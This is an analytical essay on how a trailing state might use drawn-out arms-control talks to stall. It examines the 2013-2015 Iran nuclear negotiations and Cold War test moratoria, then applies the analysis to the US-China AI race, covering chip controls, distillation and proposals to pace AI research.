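An offer of a freeze also gives the leader information, because a staller has more to lose by accepting than a sincere state does. Suppose 80% of sincere states and 20% of stallers would accept a certain freeze, and the leader thinks the laggard is equally likely to be either. Out of 100 such laggards, 40 sincere states and 10 stallers would accept, so acceptance raises the chance that the laggard is sincere from 50% to 40/50, or 80%. Refusal lowers it to 20%, below the one-third chance the leader needs for talks without a freeze.

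The result depends on the gap between the acceptance rates of sincere states (0.8) and stallers (0.2). If the freeze covers only work that a staller does not yet need, perhaps 70% of stallers would accept it too. Then 40 sincere states and 35 stallers would accept, and acceptance would raise the chance of sincerity only to 53%. Such a freeze also does little to reduce E, since the work that matters continues. A staller will readily give up a step that its engineers won't reach for another year, or a plant that has broken down, but will try to keep working on whatever is holding the programme back. To judge the offer, the leader therefore has to know where the programme's bottleneck is.

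A costly signal is an act that would burden a staller more than a sincere negotiator. If an act burdens both equally, the leader can't use it to tell them apart. Either can easily make promises, such as Iran's repeated declarations that it will never seek nuclear weapons, or use warm language, as the stallers in Glozman and colleagues' experiment did.

Giving up enriched material is stronger evidence that a state is not stalling. A state that dilutes its uranium from 20% to just under 5% keeps most of the enrichment work, but it has to redo the rest before it can make a bomb. That delay hurts a state that wants a bomb soon more than one that wants reactor fuel. Letting inspectors into centrifuge workshops also hurts a stalling state more, because it makes a secret second plant harder to equip. Both steps are weaker evidence if the state can reverse them quickly or has already decided to wait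 several years.

### The interim deal of November 2013

Iran and six powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) agreed on the *Joint Plan of Action* in Geneva on 24 November 2013. The interim freeze was meant to last six months from 20 January 2014 while they negotiated a final agreement, and they could renew it by mutual consent.

| Part of the programme | What Iran agreed to | What it could still do |
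|---|---|---|
| Uranium enriched to 20% | Make no more; dilute half of the gas and turn the rest into oxide | Keep the oxide to make fuel for its Tehran reactor |
| Uranium enriched to 5% | Turn newly enriched gas into oxide once a conversion plant was ready | Go on enriching, and keep its existing stock |
| Centrifuges | Install no more, leave idle ones idle, and build only replacements | Run those already enriching |
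| Research | Accumulate no enriched uranium from it | Continue its existing tests of advanced centrifuges |
| Arak reactor, which could have produced plutonium | Add no fuel, heavy water or major parts | Keep the unfinished reactor |

Inspectors could visit the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow every day, and centrifuge workshops and uranium mines by arrangement. In return, the six powers suspended some sanctions, released some of Iran's frozen oil money and promised not to impose new sanctions over its nuclear programme.

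Turning uranium gas into oxide matters because centrifuges can only enrich gas. Iran could convert the oxide back, but it had promised not to build the equipment to do so, and inspectors would probably notice if it did. When the deal took effect, Iran had 209.1 kilograms of gas enriched to 20%. By August 2014 it had diluted about 108 kilograms and fed another 100 into the conversion process, according to the IAEA's *Status of Iran's Nuclear Programme in relation to the Joint Plan* (2014). The agency had sealed or sampled the remaining 0.7 kilograms.

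The IAEA's last report on the deal, in the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2016), covers the full two years. Iran had not enriched uranium above 5% at any declared plant, had made no further advances at Natanz, Fordow or Arak, and had fed 4,334 kilograms of its less enriched gas into the conversion process.

The deal also lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Albright (2014) estimated this time in *Negotiations On Iran's Nuclear Program*, February 2014 testimony to the US Senate for the Institute for Science and International Security. The estimate was at least 1 to 1.6 months without the deal and at least 1.9 to 2.2 months with it. Though the gain was small, the daily visits let other governments use most of it to respond. Albright also estimated that without a deal, Iran could have become able by mid-2014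 to make enough material for a bomb before anyone detected it.

These findings all concern places that Iran had declared. Rauf notes in *Iran's nuclear programme and international concerns*, a review of 2014 for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, that the IAEA kept reporting that it could not rule out undeclared material or activities. The freeze on North Korea's plutonium in the 1990s had the same weakness. Inspection was at least inexpensive, as the IAEA expected to need about €5.5 million for its extra work up to June 2015.

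### What the freeze left out

The deal's most important gap was that it let Iran continue its research. Iran had about 1,000 IR-2m centrifuges at its main Natanz plant, which enrich uranium three to five times as fast as its older IR-1 model. These had to stand idle, but Iran could keep testing a linked group of 164 IR-2m centrifuges at a smaller pilot plant. Engineers there complied with the rule against accumulating enriched uranium by mixing it back with the waste, which turned it into natural uranium again. Albright pointed out that they could measure the enrichment before mixing, while inspectors saw only the mixed uranium. He expected Iran to end the interim period much better able to use the IR-2m on a large scale.

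Manufacturing was another gap in the deal. Heinonen (2014), in *Testimony of Olli Heinonen of the Belfer Center*, told the House of Representatives that the deal limited the production of rotors, the spinning part of a centrifuge, but not of other key components. Albright added that Iran could use the time to buy scarce goods abroad, such as carbon fibre and vacuum pumps. Both men were describing a state that is behind, already has plenty of machines, and stops installing more while it works on what it will need next. In October 2014 Iran had 15,420 IR-1 centrifuges at its main plant and was running only 9,156 of them.

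A dispute in November 2014 tested the limits on research. An IAEA report showed that Iran had begun to feed uranium gas into an IR-5, an advanced centrifuge it had not run on gas before. Albright and Stricker write in *A Note on Iran's IR-5 Centrifuge Feeding* that their institute noticed this and e-mailed American officials, who were negotiating with Iran in Oman. Within days the State Department said it had raised the matter with Iran, which had agreed to stop. Iran's atomic energy organisation denied any breach, according to the Belfer Center's *Belfer Iran Brief*.

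The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Update on Iran's Nuclear Program* treated the IR-5 episode as part of a pattern of minor infractions by which Iran tested whether it would be punished. That is possible, but a laboratory following its own schedule might have done the same thing, and the text of the deal was vague. In December, Albright and Stricker (2014) conceded in *Update on IR-5 Centrifuge Issue* that there was still no definitive answer on whether it was a violation. Whatever Iran intended, it stopped within days because inspectors published details and Washington complained at once. If the stronger side had let the matter pass, it would have invited another test.

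It is hard to say how much Iran gained from the research it was allowed to do. The 2015 agreement kept advanced centrifuges out of the underground plant at Natanz. Iran began running 174 IR-2m centrifuges there in 2020, two years after the United States abandoned the agreement (Murphy 2020, *Iran Feeds Uranium Gas into Advanced Centrifuges Underground*, Reuters). The interim tests may have helped, but so may Iran's work before and after them.

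### Deadlines and extensions

A deadline is supposed to force a stalling state to choose between settling and losing the talks. In the *Joint Plan of Action*, the parties aimed to conclude a final agreement within a year. They missed the 20 July 2014 deadline and extended the interim deal to 24 November, then missed that date and extended it to 30 June 2015. When June ended, they asked the IAEA to carry on "until further communication". They reached agreement on 14 July 2015, nearly twenty months after the interim deal.

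A deadline only works if the laggard believes that the leader would rather end the talks than continue them, and a good freeze makes this harder to believe. With E at 1, the leader in the opening example should keep talking even if it thinks there is only a 10% chance that the laggard is sincere, and the laggard can work this out too. After the November deadline passed, Secretary of State John Kerry said that "we would be fools to walk away", according to PBS's *Talks to continue on limiting Iran's nuclear program* (2014). Kerry had good reasons to say so, but his statement gave Iran reason to think that the next deadline might be soft too.

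Analysts disagreed about which side gained from an extension. Albright had warned in February that delay favoured Iran, because research and purchasing continued. Mark Fitzpatrick, of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, told VOA (2014) in November that delay benefited Western countries as long as the deal kept Iran from adding centrifuges or enriching to higher levels. Fitzpatrick judged the programme by its machines and material, while Albright also considered what its engineers learned. A freeze with gaps becomes less favourable to the leader over time, though talking can still be worthwhile. If unfrozen research raises E by 1 with each extension, the leader's threshold rises from one in eleven to one in six after one extension and to three in thirteen after two.

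The six powers guarded against stalling by asking Iran for something new each time they extended the talks. According to Kerry (2014), in *Press Statement by Secretary of State John Kerry on the Extension*, Iran agreed in July to make 25 kilograms of its 20% enriched uranium oxide into reactor fuel, which would be very difficult to use in a weapon. The Arms Control Association's *P5+1 and Iran Nuclear Talks Alert, December 2* (2014) lists what diplomats said Iran had accepted in November. Iran would make another 35 kilograms into fuel, give up other ways of enriching uranium, such as lasers, and let inspectors visit its centrifuge workshops twice as often, at times of their choosing. It would also not move any of its advanced centrifuges to the next stage of development, so it would not feed gas into the IR-5 or operate the IR-2m on a large scale.

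The terms that negotiators added in November met much of Albright's objection to the original deal, which suggests that the objection was sound. The terms also made each extension a test of Iran's sincerity. Each renewal would have hurt a stalling Iran more than the one before, while a sincere Iran was giving up things it expected to trade away in the final agreement anyway.

### Keeping up the pressure

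Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, thought the Geneva agreement threw away the stronger side's main advantage. The morning after the signing, he called it "an historic mistake" and said the world had given up sanctions that took years to build in return for "cosmetic" concessions that Iran could cancel in weeks (Netanyahu, 2013, *PM Netanyahu on the Geneva agreement*).

In *Negotiations on Iran's Nuclear Program*, testimony for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, Dubowitz (2014) made the economic case in more detail. The Obama administration valued the sanctions relief at about $7 billion, which was small compared with Iran's $100 billion of foreign reserves. But Iran could freely spend only $20 billion of those reserves, so the relief increased its usable money by 35%. He argued that sanctions had also worked largely through fear, since companies avoided even legal trade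 in case the rules tightened. Once companies expected the rules to loosen, they would begin to compete for contracts, and Washington could not restore the fear at will. Dubowitz noted that Iran's currency had gained 18% on the black market in the two months since the deal.

At the same hearing, a senator worried that Iran's aim might be to weaken sanctions, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Negotiations on Iran's Nuclear Program* (2014). If other countries lost interest in enforcing the sanctions, Iran would win whether or not it signed anything. Such stalling would target the stronger side's coalition, and a freeze on centrifuges would not prevent it.

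Six months later, Cohen (2014), the Treasury official in charge of sanctions, reported in *Testimony of Under Secretary of the Treasury David S. Cohen* that this had not happened. He told the Senate that Iran's currency was about 7% weaker than when the deal was announced, inflation was about 26%, and most foreign firms were still staying out. The United States had imposed sanctions on more than 60 further people and organisations under its existing rules. Over the four months of the first extension, Iran would receive $3 to $4 billion in relief and lose another $15 billion in oil revenue.

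Cohen was defending his own department's work, but his figures covered a longer period than Dubowitz's and came after the initial optimism. They suggest that waiting was still expensive for Iran, which is what the stronger side wants during talks. They cannot show whether harsher sanctions would have produced a better agreement.

Some senators wanted to write new sanctions in advance, to take effect if Iran broke the deal or the talks failed. In principle, such a law threatens only a staller, not a sincere laggard. But the bill that Dubowitz supported, which had 59 sponsors in the Senate, also threatened Iran over terrorism and missile tests, so Iran could have kept every nuclear promise and still faced penalties. The administration blocked it. When senators called for more sanctions in November 2014, the Arms Control Association argued that these would break American commitments under the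 deal, provoke Iran to escalate, and lose Washington its allies' support. A stronger side that increases pressure during talks may drive away a sincere laggard as well as a staller, and lose the allies it needs to enforce the sanctions.

### Paying in stages

Schwarz and Sonin's argument for a stream of payments rather than a lump sum also applies to interim deals. The United States and the European Union eased their sanctions in January 2014 only after the IAEA reported that Iran had taken its first steps, according to *Implementation of the Joint Plan of Action* (2014). They released $4.2 billion of frozen oil revenue over the first six months. Under the first extension, they released another $2.8 billion over four months, in instalments that depended on Iran keeping its commitments.

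Under the 2013 deal, Iran received interim relief of $700 million a month. Monthly payments give the weaker side a reason to prolong talks. The relief was much less than the oil revenue Iran was losing, so a quick settlement would have been worth far more to it. If the relief had exceeded what the remaining sanctions cost Iran, it would have financed a stall. The stronger side can reduce this danger by paying for steps, such as each batch of uranium diluted, but then both sides have to agree on who moves first. The Belfer Center's *All in the timing* (2014) describes the order of nuclear steps and sanctions relief as the central issue in carrying out the deal.

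### The 2015 agreement and the return of sanctions

The interim deal made the final agreement easier to reach partly because it settled whether Iran could enrich uranium, the question on which the European talks had failed in 2005. Under its terms, a final agreement would include an enrichment programme within agreed limits. Iran no longer had to fear that a temporary halt would become a permanent ban, and the six powers could bargain over what those limits would be.

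The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, agreed in July 2015, capped enrichment at 3.67% for 15 years and Iran's stock of enriched uranium at 300 kilograms. In October 2014 Iran had held 8,390 kilograms of gas enriched to up to 5%. Iran also had to cut its installed centrifuges by two thirds, according to the Financial Tribune's *Adherence to JCPOA Confirmed by IAEA*. The agreement came into force in January 2016, after the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the necessary steps, and the interim deal then lapsed.

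Iran was not stalling between 2013 and 2015, at least by the end, since it signed an agreement with real limits and carried out its first obligations. Washington could not have known this in advance. The freeze was valuable because it let Washington keep negotiating for twenty months without needing to know whether Iran was stalling.

The agreement also protected the stronger side against later cheating by making the return of UN sanctions nearly automatic. Any of the parties could notify the Security Council of serious non-compliance. The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a permanent member could not use its veto to protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions formally returned a month later, though Russia and China refused to recognise them.

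Their refusal shows that an automatic rule can restore a legal obligation but cannot make governments enforce it. Dubowitz's point about companies also applies, because it may again take years to scare trade away. And a penalty for breaking an agreement has no effect on a laggard that never signs one. To deter stalling, the sanctions would have to return on a fixed date if there was no final agreement. Albright recommended something close to this in 2014, when he urged the United States to increase sanctions if the interim period ended without a final agreement. The date would be subject to the same doubts as any other deadline.

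### Continuing the leader's own programme

The stronger side can keep its own programme going during talks, so that the weaker side can't use them to slow it down. The United States learned the value of this after a pause in nuclear testing. In 1958 it and the Soviet Union, which had far fewer nuclear weapons, each stopped testing while they negotiated a ban, with no inspections to verify the pause. On 1 September 1961, while talks continued in Geneva, the Soviet Union resumed testing, and it carried out more than 40 tests in two months. According to the American government, it had been preparing them in secret for many months.

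President Kennedy concluded that the United States could not risk another uninspected moratorium on testing. One of his reasons, according to The Harvard Crimson's *The President's Speech*, was that scientists could not be expected to keep preparing tests that might never take place. An open-ended pause therefore does more harm to a leading state whose experts are free to find other work than to a government that can order its laboratories to stay ready.

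The stronger side loses little by agreeing to a short pause if it stays fully ready to resume, even if the other side is stalling. In January 1963, Kennedy postponed underground tests in Nevada during talks on a test ban. In *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*, Kennedy (1963) said that the United States was keeping its ability to resume "at any time" and would not accept another indefinite moratorium. In August, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned all tests except those underground, which would have been the hardest to verify without inspectors.

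If the leading state keeps developing its own programme during talks, the state that is behind has less reason to stop, and the leader may itself appear to be using the talks to gain time. Continuing the programme also does not address stalling by a state that, like Iran, mainly wants protection from pressure.

### When inspectors see too much

Most of these remedies depend on inspection, which a state that is behind may have good reasons to refuse even if it is negotiating sincerely. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the main obstacle to arms control is that inspectors who look closely enough to prove a state is not building a weapon may also learn how to attack that state.

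Their model has a state that could arm in secret and another that wants to stop it. Let λ be the chance that one period of secret work produces the weapon, and τ the chance that monitors detect the work if it has not yet succeeded. Let S be the largest reward the other state can offer for compliance, G what the state would gain from the finished weapon, and k the cost of the work. Leaving out the discount factor, the state complies if

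(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

The left side is what the state that is behind can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. It loses the reward if monitors catch it or if the finished weapon gives it away. With S = 4, G = 12, k = 0.2 and λ = 0.1, monitors need a 17% chance of detecting the work in each period. A state that can build the weapon faster needs closer inspection, because if it is twice as quick, so that λ is 0.2, monitors need a 44% chance.

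Inspection can also be too intrusive. The more it reveals about the inspected state's targets and weaknesses, the more the other state stands to gain by attacking, and at some point attacking becomes better than keeping the deal. An agreement is possible only if some level of inspection is enough to deter cheating and still safe for the inspected state to allow. There may be no such level when the state's secrets lie close to the banned activity. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

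Iraq is their clearest case. By 1996 it had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. To prove that it had stopped, Iraq would have had to let inspectors search Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the security office that had hidden the weapons. That office also guarded Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact plotters. Iraq obstructed inspectors mostly at sites connected to Saddam's security, and senior American officials took this as evidence that it still had weapons. The United States invaded in 2003 and found none.

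A change to the Bayesian example shows their mistake. Suppose inspection is so intrusive that only 30% of sincere states and 10% of stallers would accept it. Out of 100 laggards, half of them sincere, 35 sincere states and 45 stallers would refuse. A refusal then lowers the chance of sincerity only from 50% to 44%, whereas in the earlier example it fell to 20%. Before a leader draws any conclusion from a refusal, it should ask what a sincere state would have had to reveal.

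Inspections can sometimes be designed to prove compliance without revealing secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed letting American and Soviet inspectors go anywhere at any time to check a ban on medium-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept this itself. The 1987 treaty allowed inspections at fewer places. At one missile factory the Americans used a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type, without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Satellites can check anything large enough to see from space without bringing inspectors near secrets. If both sides trust an international agency, it can carry out inspections and keep what it learns confidential.

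The 2015 agreement with Iran also reflects this trade-off. Coe and Vaynman point out that it provided for close monitoring of enrichment plants and reactors, where inspectors would learn little else of military value, but not of military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. In 2014 Iran had refused to let the IAEA visit one such base, Parchin, and had stopped answering most questions about past weapons work. Critics saw this as concealment, and some of it probably was, but access to those bases could also have given the United States targets for a later war.

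Albright argued that Iran could safely admit its past work, because South Africa, Brazil and Libya had done so without punishment. Libya was a poor example, since NATO air strikes had helped to overthrow its leader eight years after he gave up his programme. Iran's leaders have had a more direct reason for caution since June 2025, when the United States and Israel bombed plants that inspectors had been visiting for years. Nobody has shown that the inspections helped the attackers choose their targets, but a government deciding whether to readmit inspectors has to allow for the possibility.

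## What could a trailing AI power gain from drawn-out talks?

North Korea and Iran could gain from talks that merely let their engineers keep working. But a state that is behind in artificial intelligence (AI), as China was in late 2026, faces a rival that also keeps improving its systems during the talks. Drawn-out talks therefore help the trailing state only if they slow the leader or hold off pressure that would otherwise slow the trailing state.

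### How AI differs from a bomb programme

A government that is stalling to build a bomb knows roughly how much plutonium or enriched uranium it still needs, and so how long it has to keep talking. AI has no comparable threshold, because any improvement in a model is useful, and its value depends largely on what rivals have by then. The nearest equivalent may be an AI that can do AI research without human help, because the first state to get it might then advance much faster than the others.

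While talks continue, the trailing power can also learn from the leader. Soviet engineers needed spies to copy an American bomb, but a lot of AI research is public, and customers can record a commercial model's answers and train their own model on them, which is called distillation. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company filings and other documents, and found that Chinese developers were using distillation in increasingly sophisticated ways, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

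Progress in AI is hard to see from outside. Satellite images can reveal a data centre but not whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Companies also keep their newest systems private for a while. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that American progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. It is therefore hard for either a leader or a laggard to tell whether the other has slowed down as promised.

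### What six months of talks do to a nine-month lead

Suppose the leader is nine months ahead and talks last six months. Let v_L and v_G be the speeds of the leader and the laggard during the talks, with 1 as the pace both kept before. The lead afterwards, counted in months of work at the old pace, is

9 + 6 × (v_L − v_G)

| Leader's speed | Laggard's speed | Lead after six months |
|---|---|---|
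| Half | Full | 6 months |
| Full | Full | 9 months |
| Full | Half, because of outside pressure | 12 months |
| Double | Full | 15 months |
| Double | Half, because of outside pressure | 18 months |

If talks slow the leader to half speed while the trailing power continues at full speed, the lead shrinks by half a month for every month of talks. The trailing power would need 18 months of talks to close a nine-month lead.

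Talks that only hold off pressure never reduce the lead, but they can still be valuable. If the laggard would otherwise have dropped to half speed, six months of talks save it three months of progress, whether the lead ends at nine months instead of 12 or at 15 instead of 18. Comparing only the lead before and after the talks would miss this gain.

The first row of the table probably overstates the laggard's gain, because a laggard that copies the leader has less to copy when the leader slows down. If half of its progress came from the leader's new work, the laggard would fall to three-quarters speed, and the lead would shrink to 7.5 months rather than six. The laggard might not slow down right away, since at nine months behind it still has a backlog of the leader's earlier work to learn from.

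### How far behind is China?

Estimates of the American lead in models run from about four months to about nine. A Mozilla report put China's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the lead at up to nine months in late November 2026, after Washington and the American AI companies had tightened their restrictions. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse*, also described the lead as growing to nine months, up from between three and six.

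Test scores are more confusing. In October the state newspaper China Daily reported in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) that the performance gap had shrunk to about 3%, the lowest on record. Two months later the Chinese business site Huxiu reported nearly the opposite in *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). The article put the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, at 47 on the index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, 18 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The gap had been four points in January, and American companies now held all of the top ten places.

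Some of that change comes from the test itself. The latest version of the index gives 60% of its weight to unpublished questions and 55% to complex tasks that a model carries out as an agent, and Huxiu says this exposed weaknesses in Chinese models, so the January and December figures may not be comparable. Still, American models do seem to have pulled away. The gap also grew from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month, as the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one.

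The gap also varies by skill. In July, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 32.2% on a set of cyberattack tasks run by American and British government testers. The top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

Estimates of a lead in months may be slow to reflect an acceleration that test scores already show. One common measure is how long ago the leader had a model as good as the laggard's best one today. In the example where the leader doubles its speed, the laggard ends the talks at the level the leader had reached three months before they began. By this measure it is still nine months behind, as it was at the start, but at its own pace it would need 15 months to reach the leader's present level.

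The gap in chips is far longer. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips while they tried to develop their own, and that they were "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The H200 is a second-tier chip and the best that China can buy under licence. Bessent was defending the administration's policy and gave no precise figure. If the gap is even roughly that long, China could not close it during a negotiation, but talks can affect its access to foreign chips.

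### Algorithms and computing power

Chinese models can be months behind while Chinese chips are years behind, partly because a better algorithm can do the work of more chips. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the American company Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and outsiders usually overestimated the number.

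Lacking the best chips could still hold a laggard back, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A laggard with few chips can copy an algorithm more easily than discover one.

A trailing power may gain less than the leader even from techniques it copies. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses techniques that help mainly in very large training runs. In one made-up example, a technique multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a small run and by 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. A trailing power that could only do small runs would gain little from knowing about it.

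### The leader is speeding up

The best public evidence on the leader's pace comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

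Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. If the trailing side kept its old pace, a nine-month lead would grow over six months to 9.6 months at 1.1 times the leader's old pace, 11.4 months at 1.4 times and 20.4 months at 2.9 times. METR compared Anthropic with its own past rather than with Chinese companies, so the lead would grow more slowly if those companies have also sped up.

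OpenAI has published data that look even more dramatic. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of its training. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, the logarithm of perplexity has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. This doesn't mean OpenAI's models are improving seven times faster at everything, because, as Kaplan points out, the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

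### Could talks slow the leader?

Some scientists in the leading AI power want to slow down, whereas no American government offered to dismantle its own arsenal to keep North Korea at the table. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on perplexity, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan is interested in such shared measures, and writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", meaning AI that builds better AI with nobody in control.

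If American companies slowed down for safety reasons, China would gain time without negotiating. Talks matter if Washington would refuse to slow down alone. Most people who discuss a pause want a mutual one, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, and the campaign group Pause AI asks for a treaty that China would also have to sign. If both sides stopped completely, a nine-month lead would stay at nine months. The trailing side gains from stalling only if the leader slows down first, perhaps as a gesture during the talks, while the trailing side keeps going. The United States took a similar risk when it stopped nuclear tests in 1958 without inspections.

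One published plan gives an idea of how large such a slowdown might be. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies move chips from research on more capable models to other work, such as serving customers. In their example, this research falls from 66% of a company's computing power to 20%, or about 30% of its former level. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which progress on algorithms depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments. In that model, the pace of discovery would fall to about 55% of its former level (the square root of 0.30), close to the half speed in the first row of the table. The real effect could be greater, because AI systems now do much of the labour and run on the same chips.

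To show that it was following the plan, each company would log all its computing jobs, sort them by purpose and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would then verify the totals. Dean and Larsen accept that the basic version would not withstand determined cheating, but argue that extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. This assumes that companies would give auditors very wide access.

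METR's experience suggests how difficult that would be between rival states. Anthropic let METR see a great deal, then removed from the public report most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said it was protecting information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Coe and Vaynman's argument that nuclear inspectors may learn where to bomb applies here in a slightly different form, since an AI inspector may learn how to catch up.

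### Progress that the leader saves for later

A slowdown may also help the laggard less than it seems to. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) modelled several ways of slowing AI companies and what happens when the limits end. If a rule restricts only which models companies may train, their researchers will keep finding better algorithms and save them for later. When the rule lapses, or a company breaks it, the company can use these algorithms all at once and return close to the path it was on before the rule.

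Suppose the leader's models are nine months ahead. During six months of talks, it trains no better model but continues its research, while the laggard works at full speed. The lead in models falls to three months, but it could return to nearly nine soon after the talks end. The laggard would have to use its improved position quickly, for instance by signing an agreement while the lead was still small.

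Espionage could make the trailing power's gain more lasting. Larsen and colleagues warn that rivals can steal the unused algorithms, or learn them through leaks, in which case the laggard speeds up while the leader is holding back. They still favour a limit, because even a temporary delay gives people more time to prepare, but they would rather restrict the search for new algorithms as well. That added restriction would make theft less of a danger to a leader worried about stalling, but would also leave it with less in reserve if the laggard cheats. Larsen and colleagues assume companies under a common standard rather than two hostile states, and do not estimate how likely theft is.

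### What a delay in chip controls is worth

China has more reason to want protection from chip controls than from any attack on its data centres. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, told the Senate in December 2025 that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap (Chhabra 2025). Anthropic also treats computing power as the most important ingredient of advanced AI in a strategy paper that sets out two scenarios for 2028, and concludes that America's main task is to avoid making it easier for China to catch up. On this view, talks that delayed or relaxed the controls would be a serious mistake.

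The value of a delay depends on which controls it affects. Chinese companies are ordering few H200s, so a promise to keep selling them might be worth little. Rented computing power abroad seems to matter more. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but expects to need 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If the whole Chinese industry slowed as much, it would run at half speed, so talks that delayed the cutoff by six months would save it the three months shown in the table.

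That is a rough estimate based on one company's fears about a complete cut. A firm can release fewer models and make each one a bigger advance, and firms with their own data centres would suffer less. But other companies also report delays. Tencent said in November that its next model would be late, and Alibaba said growth in its cloud business would slow and not recover until 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026).

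Delay is also worth more to China if it can buy chips during the talks. Those chips will keep working after the talks fail, whereas access to a rented data centre ends as soon as rental is banned. A leading power that wants to keep talking without giving away much could therefore allow rental for a fixed period while still restricting chip sales.

So far, talks have given China limited protection. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the rules on advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies can rent. Three days later President Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president, met in Shenzhen. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that this was their third meeting of the year, that they expected to meet again in December, and that a trade truce was in force until 10 January 2027. The prospect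 of a summit was therefore not enough to hold off the new controls. The talks may still have delayed the controls earlier in the year, or made them milder, but the public record does not show what Washington would have done without the talks.

Governments also can't negotiate away all of the pressure, because companies can guard their models against copying whether or not diplomats are meeting. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies majority-owned by Chinese entities, wherever they operate. Parekh describes American AI companies and Washington acting together in November 2026 to block smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation.

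### When the laggard should want a quick deal

Unlike Iran or North Korea, a trailing AI power that expects to fall further behind has an incentive to reach a deal quickly. Suppose the leader is nine months ahead and works at twice its old pace for six months, then at four times that old pace for the next six, while the laggard keeps its old pace. The lead grows to 15 months and then to 33. Even if the laggard doubled its pace in the second half of the year, the lead would still reach 27 months. An immediate deal that held both sides to the old pace would have kept the lead at nine months.

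The laggard would also have less to offer. Its main concession is to restrain its own programme, and the leader will concede more in return to a close rival than to one almost three years behind. So the laggard should try to settle early, and the leader has a reason to draw out the talks, as in the ten-period example with a laggard in decline.

The strength of this argument depends on whether AI research can keep speeding itself up. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, thinks it may. She roughly estimates that AI would have to make researchers' labour four to nine times as productive to double the overall pace, because progress also depends on other things. The required multiple may now be about ten, since the easier discoveries have been made. Anthropic staff informally estimate that AI has made them about 12 times as productive. If the acceleration compounds, Cotra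 writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year.

By the same reasoning, the acceleration could fade, because as discoveries get harder, AI has to help more and more just to keep the pace from falling. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year, but much of its evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, reports that experts were divided at a July 2025 workshop on the subject held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. Some saw a path to rapid acceleration, while others saw an ordinary extension of existing software tools. The later measurements favour the first group, but they cover too short a period to show how far the process can go.

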